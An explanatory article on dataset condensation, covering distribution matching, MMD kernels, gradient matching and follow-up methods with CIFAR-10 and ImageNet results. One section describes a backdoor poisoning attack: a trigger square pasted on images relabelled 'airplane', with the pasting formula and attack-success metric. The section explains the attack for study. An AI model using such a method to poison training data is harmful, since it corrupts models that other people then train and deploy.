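# How dataset condensation works, and why condensed datasets inherit the flaws of their source data

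## What is a condensed dataset, and what is it for?

Dataset condensation, which many papers call dataset distillation, is a machine learning technique that replaces a large training set (the source data) with a much smaller synthetic one. For example, CIFAR-10, a standard image-recognition dataset, has 50,000 training images in ten classes such as airplane, frog and ship. A condensed version may hold 100 synthetic images, ten per class. An optimisation procedure computes their pixel values so that a network trained on them would classify new photographs nearly as well as one trained on all 50,000 originals.

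Condensing 50,000 images into 100 preserves some properties of the source data and loses others. The source data may contain wrong labels, unbalanced samples, private records or examples planted by an attacker, and the basic method has no step that separates these from the useful content. Most of what researchers know about this comes from small image classifiers, such as those trained on CIFAR-10.

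### How a network trains

A classifier's training set is a list of images, each paired with its correct label. The classifier is a neural network, a function with many adjustable values called weights. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the network takes 3,072 numbers as input and returns a probability for each of the ten classes.

The loss measures how wrong those probabilities are. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. It is about 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, and about 2.3 if it was 0.1. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. Training computes the gradient on a small batch of images, moves every weight a short step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. The learning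 rate sets the length of each step.

By the time the network classifies an image, it has turned the pixels into a shorter list of numbers, called the image's features or embedding. Images of the same class tend to have similar features, which makes features convenient for comparing real and synthetic images.

In ordinary training, the images stay fixed and the weights change. Pixels are numbers too, so a computer can also calculate how the loss changes with each pixel, and condensation uses this to adjust the images. A condensed set of 100 CIFAR-10 images contains 307,200 adjustable numbers.

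### The objective

Write $T$ for the source data, $S$ for the condensed set, and $\theta_T$ and $\theta_S$ for the weights that result from training on each. Zhao and Bilen (2021), in *Dataset Condensation with Distribution Matching*, state the goal as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f_{\theta_T}(x),y)\big] \;\simeq\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f_{\theta_S}(x),y)\big],$$

where $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $\ell$ is the loss, and $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}$ is the average over images and labels drawn from the real distribution $P$, including images that neither training set contains. In words, the two models should have about the same expected loss on unseen data. Mittal, Mehra and Kimball (2026), in *Rethinking Dataset Distillation for Classification*, turn this into a minimisation: fix the size of $S$, then make the absolute difference between the two sides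 as small as possible. Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dataset Distillation*, leave the source-trained model out and simply ask for the $S$ that gives the lowest test loss. The two versions rarely conflict, since a condensed set nearly always produces the weaker model. They do differ in their standard of success. Under the first, the model trained on the source data is the standard, whatever its faults. (Equal average loss does not by itself mean the same mistakes on the same images.)

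Nobody can compute an average over all unseen images, so every method minimises a substitute that it can calculate from the source data. Dey and colleagues point out that this assumes a condensed set with a low value of the substitute will also train a good model. Families of methods differ mainly in the substitute they use.

### The first formulation

Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2018), in *Dataset Distillation*, used the most direct substitute available, the loss on the source data of a network trained on the condensed set. In the simplest case, training is a single step. The network starts with weights $\theta_0$ and takes one step on the condensed images with learning rate $\eta$:

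$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(S,\theta_0).$$

The procedure then measures how well the new weights do on real images, and picks the condensed images and the learning rate that make this loss smallest:

$$\min_{S,\,\eta}\;\ell(T,\theta_1).$$

The labels of the condensed images stay fixed; only pixels and learning rate change. With full training in place of one step, this becomes one optimisation problem nested inside another, which mathematicians call a bilevel problem:

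$$S^* = \arg\min_S\;\ell(T,\theta_S)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta_S=\arg\min_\theta\;\ell(S,\theta).$$

The inner problem is to train a network on the condensed images, and the outer problem is to adjust those images until the network does well on the source data.

How well a condensed dataset works depends heavily on the network's starting weights. When Wang and colleagues optimised 100 CIFAR-10 images for one set of starting weights, training on them raised that network's accuracy from 8.8% to 54.0%, compared with about 80% for the same design trained on the full data. The images looked like noise because their pixels encoded details of those weights along with the content of the dataset. To make images that would work for any network of the same design, they drew new random weights at every round and minimised the average loss. Accuracy fell to 36.8%, which was still higher than the 21.3%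 from 100 real images picked at random.

Their analysis of linear regression suggests why a random start is so much harder. Let each input have $D$ numbers, and let the condensed set be $M$ inputs, stacked as the rows of a matrix $X$, with target values $t$. One step of training gives

$$\theta_1=\Big(I-\frac{\eta}{M}X^\top X\Big)\theta_0+\frac{\eta}{M}X^\top t.$$

For $\theta_1$ to be correct for every possible $\theta_0$, the bracketed term multiplying $\theta_0$ must be zero. This requires $X^\top X$ to have full rank $D$, which is impossible with fewer than $D$ examples. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, that would mean at least 3,072 images, not 100. The bound does not carry over directly to neural networks with random starting weights, because the networks are not linear and the weights are not arbitrary. Still, it led the researchers to focus on starting weights that behave alike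 and to train for several steps instead of one.

Several steps cost more. By the chain rule, the derivative of the outer loss with respect to the condensed images after a single step is

$$\frac{\partial\,\ell(T,\theta_1)}{\partial S}=-\eta\,\Big[\frac{\partial}{\partial S}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(S,\theta_0)\Big]^\top\nabla_\theta\,\ell(T,\theta_1).$$

The bracket holds the derivative of a gradient, so it contains a second derivative of the loss for every pairing of a pixel with a weight. Programs avoid writing out this large table by computing its product with a vector directly, but this still takes more computation than an ordinary gradient. The final weights depend on the images through all $k$ training steps, so the program has to work backwards through every step, and must either store each intermediate network or reconstruct it. It then adjusts the pixels slightly and starts again. Wang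 and colleagues kept this manageable by training for only 30 steps (ten, repeated three times), whereas normal training takes tens of thousands.

Later researchers looked for objectives that needed less computation. One of them, gradient matching, avoids working back through the whole training run. Even so, according to Zhao and Bilen, the leading version in 2021 needed 15 hours on a graphics processor to make 500 CIFAR-10 images, as long as it takes to train six networks on the full dataset. Their own method, distribution matching, removes the nested problem. Accuracy has also risen. For CIFAR-10 with ten images per class, *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (Liu and Du, 2025) lists 65.3% for a trajectory-matching method from 2022 and 70.8% for a distribution-matching method from 2024.

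### Coresets and knowledge distillation

A simpler way to shrink a dataset is to keep some of the real images and discard the rest. The result is called a coreset. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues, 2025) defines coreset selection as having the same aim of low expected loss, with the added condition that the small set be a subset of the source data. The images can be chosen at random or by a rule. Herding, for instance, adds one image at a time so that the average features of the selection stay close to those of the whole dataset. Zhao and Bilen argue that a coreset is limited to the information in its chosen images, whereas a synthetic image can combine information from many real ones. On Tiny ImageNet, a benchmark with 200 classes, a network trained on their condensed set of 50 images per class reached 24.1% accuracy, compared with 16.7%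 for herding.

That advantage has not held up well at larger scale. Mittal and colleagues compared seven recent condensation methods with four methods of selecting a coreset of real images on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training images. With ten images per class and ordinary labels, a ResNet-18 (a common mid-sized network) reached 15.6% accuracy on the best condensed set and 18.9% on the best coreset. With 50 per class, it reached 39.3% and 43.5%. The best coreset took six hours to select at either size, while the best condensed set took about 13 hours to produce at ten images per class and 52 hours at 50. Condensation did better only in some tests with ten images per class on ImageNette, an easy ten-class subset.

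Dey and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after testing mostly different methods. Of five condensation methods built for large datasets, only RDED reliably beat random real images on ImageNet-1K with ordinary labels. RDED assembles its images from patches of real photographs, which puts it partway between condensation and a coreset. The team then built an improved patch-based method that beat the best coresets in their tests. On the smaller images of Tiny ImageNet, trajectory matching, an older approach, outperformed both random images and coresets with a small network. However, the two studies report different accuracies for the same baseline. A ResNet-18 trained on fifty random real images per class reached 39.2% in one study and 28.5% in the other. This difference can only come from how each team trained and tested its networks, and it is as large as many of the gains reported in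 condensation papers.

Knowledge distillation has a similar name but shrinks the model, whereas condensation shrinks the dataset. In knowledge distillation, a large network, the teacher, labels images with a probability for every class (a soft label), and a smaller network, the student, trains to reproduce those probabilities. *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories* (2022) contrasts ordinary data compression, which tries to preserve the images themselves, with condensation, which needs to keep only enough task-related information for a model to generalise.

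In practice, many condensation methods for large datasets combine these techniques, supplying the condensed images together with a teacher's soft labels, often a new one for every crop or distortion of an image. The soft labels can improve accuracy more than the condensed images do. In tests by Dey and colleagues, a network trained on 50 images per class from a well-known method, SRe2L, reached 9.8% accuracy with ordinary labels and 52.6% with abundant soft labels. With random real photographs, the same change in labels raised accuracy from 28.5% to 58.1%.

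### Uses

Making a condensed set takes so much processing that it saves computation overall only if many models are trained on it. This is the case in architecture search, which automatically compares many candidate network designs and has to train each one to rank it. Zhao and Bilen cite an exhaustive search on CIFAR-10 that took 100 years of processor time, though training any one of the best designs took less than a couple of hours. Such a search can use a condensed set in place of the full data while it narrows down the candidates.

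Continual learning is the other standard application. A model that learns one task after another tends to forget the early ones, and a common remedy is to store a few old examples and keep training on them. Condensed images are proposed for this purpose because they should hold more useful information than the same number of real ones. Zhao and Bilen tested their method on both applications, and *Memory-efficient Continual Learning with Prototypical Exemplar Condensation* (2026) is a recent attempt to use condensation for continual learning.

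Condensed datasets can also make data easier to share. A hundred CIFAR-10 images take up about 0.3 megabytes uncompressed, and the full training set about 150. *Efficient Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Models via Statistical Flow Matching* (2026) lists possible uses such as updates for devices with weak connections, exchange between sites, and collaboration that protects privacy "to some extent", though whether condensed data does protect privacy is disputed. Liu and Du describe prototypes for medical imaging and for federated learning, in which hospitals or phones send small synthetic sets to a common server in place of raw records.

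All of these uses are still at the research stage. Researchers have tested condensed data on standard benchmarks for architecture search and continual learning, and on a smaller scale for federated learning and medical imaging. Delivery to edge devices and exchange between sites are still mostly suggestions. None of these works reports an organisation that relies on condensed data in a working product, though that is weak evidence about what companies do privately. Liu and Du list poor scaling to large datasets, poor transfer between network designs, and vulnerability to attack among the problems that hold back large-scale deployment.

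### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning means deliberately altering training data to change how a model behaves. Some poisoning only lowers accuracy or makes the model confuse one class with another. Other poisoning plants a backdoor, so that the model works normally unless its input contains a certain mark, which triggers an error the attacker chose.

Suppose an attacker can edit the CIFAR-10 training set. He picks 500 of the 50,000 images, pastes a small white square into the same corner of each, and changes their labels to "airplane". The white square is the trigger and airplane is the target class. The poisoning rate is 500 out of 50,000, or 1%. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation*, write the pasting step as

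$$x' = x\,(1-m)+t\,m,$$

where $x$ is the clean image, $t$ contains the trigger, and the mask $m$ equals 1 at the pixels the trigger covers and 0 everywhere else. An unsuspecting engineer then condenses the poisoned data to 100 images, and a customer trains a network on them. That network is the downstream model.

Two numbers describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is the downstream model's accuracy on ordinary test photographs. The attack success rate is the share of test photographs with the white square pasted on that the model assigns to the target class. If the model labels 9,000 out of 10,000 as airplanes, the rate is 90%. An accurate model with no backdoor would still score around 10%, because Liu and colleagues put the trigger on the entire test set, and a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images are already airplanes.

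An attacker wants a backdoor to have a high attack success rate while leaving clean accuracy normal, so that a customer who tests the model only on ordinary photographs notices nothing. The attacker can either tamper with the source data before someone honest condenses it, as in this example, or condense the data himself and sell the result.

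## How does distribution matching make synthetic images?

Distribution matching makes synthetic images of a class, such as frogs, whose average features nearly match those of the real images across many different networks. It doesn't train any network on the synthetic images while making them. Zhao and Bilen proposed the method in 2021 and presented it at the WACV computer vision conference in 2023. The method relies on the assumption that if the features match, a model trained on the synthetic frogs will learn roughly what it would have learned from the real ones. Most later work on the method tries to make this assumption hold better.

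### The procedure

To condense CIFAR-10 to ten images per class, the procedure first copies ten random real images from each class. These copies are the starting point for the synthetic images. Each keeps the label of its class throughout, and only its pixels change. The procedure then repeats the following steps 20,000 times:

1. Create a small convolutional network with new random weights, without the final classification layer, so that its output is a list of features.
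2. For each class, take 256 random real images and all the synthetic images of that class.
3. Choose one random distortion for the class, such as a certain rotation or crop, and apply it to both groups.
4. Compute the features of every image, average them within each group, and take the squared distance between the two averages.
5. Add up these distances over all classes, compute how the sum changes with each synthetic pixel, and move the pixels a short step in the direction that lowers it.

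For a class $c$ with real images $T_c$ and synthetic images $S_c$, the loss is

$$L_c=\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\omega}\left\|\frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{x\in T_c}\psi_\theta(A_\omega(x))-\frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{s\in S_c}\psi_\theta(A_\omega(s))\right\|^2,$$

where $\psi_\theta(x)$ is the list of features that a network with random weights $\theta$ computes from image $x$, and $A_\omega$ is a distortion with random setting $\omega$. The expectation is an average over networks and distortions. Each round estimates it from a single network, a single distortion per class and a batch of real images.

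The network's weights do not change during a round, so one ordinary backward pass gives the pixel gradients, without backpropagating through a training run or computing second derivatives. The loss for each class depends only on that class's images, so separate machines can condense the classes in parallel. The only setting Zhao and Bilen had to tune was the learning rate for the pixels.

Both groups get the same distortion so that a difference between their averages reflects the images themselves, not a rotation applied to only one group. Downstream models usually train on distorted images too, and Zhao and Bilen wanted the synthetic images to stay useful when distorted.

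Traces of the real images used as starting points remain visible in the synthetic images. *M3D* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared images from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, before and after condensation. The condensed images looked like the original photographs with a texture added.

### A worked example

Suppose a class has three real images and two synthetic ones, each with two features. The real features are (1,0), (3,2) and (2,4), with mean (2,2). The synthetic features are (0,0) and (2,0), with mean (1,0). The means differ by (1,2), so the loss is $1^2+2^2=5$.

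To keep the gradient simple, let the features be the pixels themselves. Writing $\bar x$ and $\bar s$ for the two means, the gradient for each synthetic point $s_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j}=-\frac{2}{|S_c|}(\bar x-\bar s)=-(1,2).$$

With a step size of 0.5, each point moves by (0.5,1), which takes the pair to (0.5,1) and (2.5,1). Their mean is then (1.5,1), the gap is (0.5,1), and the loss falls to 1.25. Each further step halves the gap again, and the points approach (1,2) and (3,2), where the loss is zero.

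However, the two points always move together, so the distance and direction between them stay the same. Among the real images, the second feature ranges from 0 to 4, while both synthetic images end with a value of 2. The loss has matched the mean without changing the spread. The real images influence the result only through their mean, so a mislabelled or doctored image that shifts the mean also shifts the synthetic images.

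In an actual network the features are a nonlinear function of the pixels, and the gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j}=-\frac{2}{|S_c|}\,J_j^\top(\bar x-\bar s),$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar s$ are now mean features and $J_j$ is the table of derivatives of the features of image $j$ with respect to its pixels. This table differs from image to image and from network to network, so real synthetic images do not all move in step.

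### Maximum mean discrepancy

The loss is a form of maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. To compute it, choose a family of functions $\mathcal F$, average each function over both distributions, and take the largest difference:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim Q}[f(s)]\Big).$$

The family of functions determines which differences the MMD measures. Suppose it contains only linear functions $f(z)=w\cdot z$, where $w$ has length at most 1. The difference is then largest when $w$ has length 1 and points from one mean to the other, so the MMD is the distance between the means. At the start of the worked example, this distance is $\sqrt5$, and the loss of 5 is its square.

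A richer family can also detect differences in spread and shape. The usual way to get one is to choose a kernel $k(x,x')$, which measures how similar two inputs are, and to use the functions that can be built from it (formally, the unit ball of a reproducing kernel Hilbert space). The squared MMD then has a convenient form:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(s,s')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,s)].$$

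This is the average similarity among real inputs plus the average similarity among synthetic inputs, minus twice the average similarity between the two groups. With some kernels, including the Gaussian, the result is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

Zhao and Bilen start from the general definition, but replace the search for the largest difference with an average over random networks. Multiplying out the square in their loss shows what this does. Leaving distortions aside, the loss is the squared MMD for the kernel

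$$k(x,x')=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\psi_\theta(x)\cdot\psi_\theta(x')\big],$$

which is large when random networks tend to give two images similar features. The method therefore does minimise an MMD, though with a kernel that is a by-product of the network's design and of the way its weights are drawn. Zhao and Bilen do not prove that this kernel can tell any two distributions apart.

### Why untrained networks work

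A network with random weights has learned nothing about frogs or ships, so it may seem odd that its features are any use. Zhao and Bilen point to earlier findings that such features work surprisingly well in several vision tasks, and that random networks roughly preserve distances, keeping images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. They add that many weak sets of features can together give a full description of an image. (If a random network gives every class equal probability, matching its average features is also equivalent, up to constant factors, to matching the gradients of its last layer.)

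Nonlinear features also help because they can turn a difference in spread into a difference in means. For example, the points −1 and 1 have mean 0, and so do two points at 0. The standard nonlinearity in these networks replaces negative numbers with zero, which changes the means to 0.5 and 0. Matching average features in many random networks can therefore constrain more about the synthetic images than their average.

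In *Supplementary of Dataset Condensation with Distribution Matching*, Zhao and Bilen removed the networks and distortions and matched average pixels directly. Models trained on the resulting images reached 22.7%, 34.9% and 50.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1, 10 and 50 images per class. These scores beat those from random real photographs (14.4%, 26.0% and 43.4%) but fell well short of the full method with 10 and 50 images per class. Because the test removed networks and distortions together, it does not show how much each contributes.

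Zhao, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Improved Distribution Matching for Dataset Condensation* that random networks are not valid embedding functions for MMD, because random weights come from a simple distribution that covers only a small fraction of what the network could compute. This seems too strong as a formal claim, since the average over networks does define a kernel. The more serious worry is practical: some features that matter for classification may appear only after training, and random networks may barely respond to them. When the team examined the features of condensed images, they found that the class means matched but individual images were scattered around them, so different classes overlapped.

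Zhao and Bilen also tested whether trained networks work better than random ones. They trained 1,000 networks on CIFAR-10, saved them at various stages, and grouped them by accuracy. With ten condensed images per class, models trained on the images reached 48.9% accuracy when the images were made with random networks, 51.1% with the best group of partly trained networks, and 48.2% with the most accurate networks. With 50 per class, the most accurate networks were the worst choice, at 60.0% compared with 63.0% for random ones. Weak networks produced blurry images with checkerboard patterns and strong networks produced colourful images with twisted patterns, but both kinds trained models about equally well.

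On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, however, Zhao and colleagues found that trained networks produced clearly better condensed sets than networks with random weights. They trained 600 networks for between 10 and 60 epochs (passes through the training data), and the trained networks did better at every stage. Condensing this harder dataset may require features that random weights do not supply.

The network's design also matters. In *Feature extractor comparison for distribution matching framework in dataset distillation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran the method on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of network. A small convolutional network with random weights worked well, but an untrained ResNet-18 led to an accuracy of at most 20%. The small network's features were best after about three epochs of training, and after more than five they were worse than those from random weights. Li and colleagues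 attribute the decline to overfitting and to classification training pushing the classes apart.

They also found little difference between drawing a new convolutional network every round and using one fixed network. This counts against the idea that the method works by combining many weak descriptions, at least for convolutional networks. New random weights did help a great deal for a plain network without convolutions. Random networks probably succeed on CIFAR-10 largely because the convolutional structure suits images even before training.

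### The original results

In its original form, distribution matching reached 26.0%, 48.9% and 63.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1, 10 and 50 images per class, compared with 84.8% for the same small network trained on all 50,000 images. DSA, a gradient-matching method and the leading rival at the time, did better at the two smaller sizes (28.8% and 52.1%) but worse at 50 images per class (60.6%). Zhao and Bilen suggest that DSA's short inner training runs fit a small condensed set well but a larger one poorly.

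The more important advantage was speed, which made larger datasets feasible. With 50 images per class, distribution matching took under 20 minutes to reach the accuracy that DSA reached in 15 hours. On ImageNet-1K, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, the team produced condensed sets of all three sizes in 28 hours on ten processors. Accuracy with 50 images per class was only 11.4%, compared with 7.5% for random photographs.

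Training on a larger condensed set of CIFAR-10, with 1,250 images per class (a quarter of the data), gave 80.8% accuracy. The advantage over random photographs shrank as the condensed sets grew, partly because a large random sample already has nearly the right mean. When condensation starts from such a sample, there is little left to correct.

Choi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *DAM*, ran the same method from random noise instead of real images and got 24.7%, 47.4% and 58.2% with 1, 10 and 50 images per class. These results are slightly lower than those from real starting images at 1 and 10 images per class, and almost five points lower at 50. Some of the gap may have other causes, since a different team ran these experiments.

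The condensed images transferred fairly well to other network designs. In tests with 50 images per class and a different normalisation layer, the small network reached 65.2% accuracy, and a ResNet-18 trained on the same images reached 57.0%. The ResNet-18 reached 47.3% when trained on DSA's images.

Results in the two standard applications were less uniform. For continual learning on CIFAR-100, with a memory of 20 images per class and the classes arriving in five groups, a model trained on condensed images reached 34.4% accuracy, compared with 24.8% for random real images. For architecture search, Zhao and Bilen ranked 720 network designs by training each on 500 condensed images. Among the top 5% of designs, this ranking had a correlation of 0.76 with the ranking from full training, while a ranking based on random real images had a correlation of about zero. But the design chosen using condensed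 images reached 82.8% accuracy after full training, slightly less than the 84.0% for the design chosen using random real images.

### Splitting images and using trained networks

Zhao and colleagues' revised method, improved distribution matching (IDM), makes three changes. The first addresses the small number of synthetic images. Ten feature lists can hardly represent the thousands that come from the real images of a class, so IDM cuts each synthetic image into quarters and enlarges each quarter to full size. Each stored image then counts as four but loses fine detail.

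For the second change, IDM keeps a queue of up to 100 networks at different stages of training. In each round it picks one at random, uses it to match features, trains it for ten steps on real data and puts it back. It also adds a new random network each round and removes one when the queue is too long.

Third, IDM adds a classification loss, which is high when the chosen network assigns a synthetic image to the wrong class. The loss has more weight when that network is accurate on real data. It is meant to keep the scattered images of different classes apart, which matching class means alone cannot do.

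IDM reached 45.6%, 58.6% and 67.5% on CIFAR-10. With one image per class, accuracy rose from 26.0% to 45.6%, partly because the downstream model now trains on four small pictures per class. In a test on CIFAR-100 with ten images per class, the queue of networks raised accuracy from 29.7% to 32.0%, the classification loss then raised it to 34.3%, and splitting finally raised it to 45.1%. The paper's text gives the last gain as 5.4 points, but its table shows 10.8. Going by the table, about two thirds of the improvement came from storing more pictures in the same space.

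Splitting images helps only up to a point. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet with one image per class, dividing each image into four raised accuracy from 5.4% to 11.2%, but dividing it into nine raised it only to 10.7%. The additional pictures didn't make up for the further loss of detail.

### Matching higher moments

M3D addresses the problem in the worked example, where the means match but the spread does not. Statisticians describe a distribution by its moments, of which the first is the mean, the second captures spread, and the third captures lopsidedness. Zhang and colleagues found large gaps in all three in the original method's condensed sets. Adding a penalty for gaps in the second moment raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ten images per class from 48.9% to 52.1%, and adding another for the third moment raised it to 53.9%.

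Instead of adding penalties one by one, M3D applies a Gaussian kernel to the features,

$$k(z,z')=\exp(-\lambda\|z-z'\|^2),$$

and minimises the resulting squared MMD. In principle this compares all moments at once. In the worked example, the synthetic points got stuck at (1,2) and (3,2), where the original loss is zero. With $\lambda=0.25$, the Gaussian version of the loss is still about 0.30 there. A gradient step would lower the second feature of one point and raise that of the other, which begins to restore the missing spread.

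M3D also splits images the way IDM does, and updates the synthetic images five times with each random network instead of once. It reached accuracies of 45.3%, 63.5% and 69.9% on CIFAR-10.

The evidence that higher moments explain this improvement is mixed. When Zhang and colleagues added only the new loss to the original method, accuracy rose from 48.9% to 54.7% with ten images per class and from 63.0% to 66.0% with 50. These gains are substantial but well short of M3D's full results. The complete method also reduced the measured gap between the means from 4.91 to 0.82, so better matching of the first moment may explain part of its higher accuracy.

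With ten images per class, Zhang and colleagues also replaced M3D's Gaussian kernel with a polynomial or linear one, and accuracy changed little. They take this as a sign of robustness, but a linear kernel compares only the mean features of each network, as the original method does. If it works about as well, most of M3D's gain probably comes from splitting and the repeated updates, and it is unclear what produced the 5.8 points they credit to the new loss.

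### Following the network through training

Random networks represent only the start of training. In *DANCE*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between real and synthetic features as a network trained on real data. For images made with the original method, the gap widened as training went on. A condensed set that matches the source data at the start of training may therefore represent it poorly later.

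IDM's queue of networks is one answer, but it requires continual training. DANCE trains just five networks in advance and saves each one's initial weights $\theta_0$ and final weights $\theta_1$. In each round it blends a pair:

$$\theta_{\text{mid}}=\lambda\theta_0+(1-\lambda)\theta_1,$$

with $\lambda$ a random number between 0 and 1. The blend stands in for a partly trained network. Its accuracy changes smoothly with $\lambda$, so the method gets features of many different qualities without saving the whole course of training.

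The second problem is that synthetic images can fall on the wrong side of the boundary between classes. Zhang and colleagues found that a network trained on real images misclassified many of the original method's synthetic images. An image labelled "cat", for example, might have features on the dog side of the boundary. DANCE therefore adds the fully trained network's classification loss, which pushes each image back towards its own class. IDM's third change is similar but uses only partly trained networks.

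DANCE reached 47.1%, 70.8% and 76.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one, ten and 50 images per class. Without splitting, it reached 56.1% with ten images per class and 71.4% with 50. With only one pre-trained network, it reached 69.2% with ten images per class. Excluding the training done in advance, one round took 0.12 seconds, compared with 0.08 for the original distribution matching method and 0.48 for IDM.

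The gains did not fully carry over to other network designs. With 50 images per class, accuracy fell from 76.1% on the small network to 68.0% on a ResNet-10 and 64.8% on a DenseNet-121. A slower gradient-matching method called IDC scored lower on the small network (74.5%) but higher on the other two (72.4% and 71.8%).

### Matching style

In *Decomposed Distribution Matching in Dataset Condensation* (2024), Rahimi Malakshan, Ebrahimi Saadabadi and colleagues keep the random networks and look for information that the final features don't capture. They distinguish an image's content (what it shows) from its style (properties such as texture and colour). The original loss uses features from the end of the network, which mostly reflect content. The team found a clear difference between the features of real and condensed images in earlier layers.

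To test whether this gap matters, they trained a model on real images from a coreset while shifting the style of those images towards that of the condensed images. Larger shifts led to lower accuracy.

Their method adds two style terms to the loss. A convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, each a grid that shows how strongly a certain pattern appears at each position. The first term matches the mean and variance of each map, averaged over the images of a class. The second matches the correlations between maps. For an image whose maps form the rows of a matrix $F$, these are the entries of the Gram matrix

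$$G=FF^\top.$$

This variance is across positions within an image. It doesn't measure how much the images of a class differ from one another, which was the problem in the worked example. To address this, a separate diversity term pushes each synthetic image away from its nearest neighbours in the same class.

With ten images per class, the method reached 53.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 4.1 points above the original. With 50 images per class, the gain was 2.6 points. On a ResNet-18, the gain was 8.3 points with ten images per class. Style matching can also be combined with other methods. On Tiny ImageNet with ten images per class, it raised IDM's accuracy from 21.9% to 23.8%.

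### Comparing the versions

The table shows accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 for the small convolutional network, with a column for each number of stored images per class. The M3D figures without splitting come from using M3D's loss in the original method.

| Method | 10, no splitting | 50, no splitting | 1, splitting | 10, splitting | 50, splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.9 | 63.0 | – | – | – |
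| Style matching | 53.0 | 65.6 | – | – | – |
| IDM | 53.0 | – | 45.6 | 58.6 | 67.5 |
| M3D | 54.7 | 66.0 | 45.3 | 63.5 | 69.9 |
| DANCE | 56.1 | 71.4 | 47.1 | 70.8 | 76.1 |

Without splitting, the four revised methods lie within about three points of one another at ten images per class. Splitting adds roughly six to fifteen points and accounts for much of the apparent progress since 2021. Figures with and without splitting are comparable in storage but not in the number of pictures the downstream model trains on. The teams also did not all train their downstream models the same way. The DANCE team, for instance, used CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, and this may explain some of its lead.

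DANCE has the best results in this group, but it dates from 2024 and newer methods may have passed it. More recent results are not always comparable. In 2025, for example, Choi and colleagues added to the original method and reached 27.1%, 49.8% and 59.5% on CIFAR-10. These results are 1 to 2.5 points above their baseline, but that baseline started from noise and did not use splitting.

Choi and colleagues were mainly interested in datasets that mix several kinds of image. PACS, for example, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. If a method matches one mean for all dogs, it averages photographs of dogs with pencil sketches of them. They tested an existing method of each main type on the cartoons in PACS. Accuracy was often more than ten points lower when they condensed the whole dataset than when they condensed the cartoons alone.

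Real datasets rarely come with labels for the kind of image, so the Domain-Aware Module (DAM) approximates them. It uses a Fourier transform to measure the strength of the broad, slowly varying patterns in each real image, sorts the images by this value, and divides them into four equal groups. Each synthetic image then gets four adjustable masks, which divide its pixels among the groups. An extra loss matches each masked version of the synthetic images to the real images in the corresponding group. DAM discards the masks at the end, so the condensed set stays the same size.

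On PACS, this raised distribution matching's accuracy from 28.7% to 34.7% with one image per class and from 46.7% to 50.9% with ten. A model trained on the full dataset reached 72.0%.

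## How do the other methods of condensation work?

Distribution matching compares the features of real and synthetic images, while three other families of methods compare how the images affect a model's training. Gradient matching compares single training steps, trajectory matching compares the weights after many steps, and kernel inducing points compares the predictions of a fully trained model. Another group of methods, built for datasets as large as ImageNet, trains a network on the source data and then uses that network or an image generator to produce the condensed set.

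### Gradient matching

In *Dataset Condensation with Gradient Matching*, Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) set a stronger goal than equal test loss. They wanted training on the condensed set to produce nearly the same weights as training on the source data, because networks with similar weights make similar predictions.

It is hard to aim directly at the final weights, which may be far from the current ones with many poor solutions in between. The team therefore tried to keep the two networks close together throughout training. Suppose both have the same weights $\theta_t$ at some point. After one more step with learning rate $\eta$, the gap between them depends only on the difference between their gradients:

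$$\theta^S_{t+1}-\theta^T_{t+1}=-\eta\,\big[\nabla_\theta\,\ell(S,\theta_t)-\nabla_\theta\,\ell(T,\theta_t)\big].$$

If the gradients match at every step, the weights never separate, and a single network can stand in for both. The objective is then

$$\min_S\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}D\big(\nabla_\theta\,\ell(S,\theta_t),\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(T,\theta_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ measures the distance between gradients, $K$ is the number of rounds, and the network trains on the condensed set between rounds.

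A later method called Teddy, which Liu and Du describe, uses an approximation that gives another reason to match gradients. For a small learning rate, a training step on the condensed images changes the loss on the source data as follows:

$$\ell(T,\theta_{t+1})\approx\ell(T,\theta_t)-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(T,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla_\theta\,\ell(S,\theta_t).$$

The step lowers the real loss if the two gradients point in similar directions and raises it if they point in opposite ones.

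The procedure runs as follows:

1. Create a network with new random weights.
2. For each class, take a batch of real images and a batch of synthetic ones, and compute the gradient of the loss on each batch.
3. Adjust the synthetic pixels to bring the two gradients closer together.
4. Train the network briefly on the whole condensed set, then return to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, start again with a new network.

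Handling one class at a time saves memory, and the average gradient of a single class is easier to match than that of a mixture of classes. The labels stay fixed. In principle the procedure could adjust them too, but the right pixels and the right label depend on each other, so learning both together is difficult.

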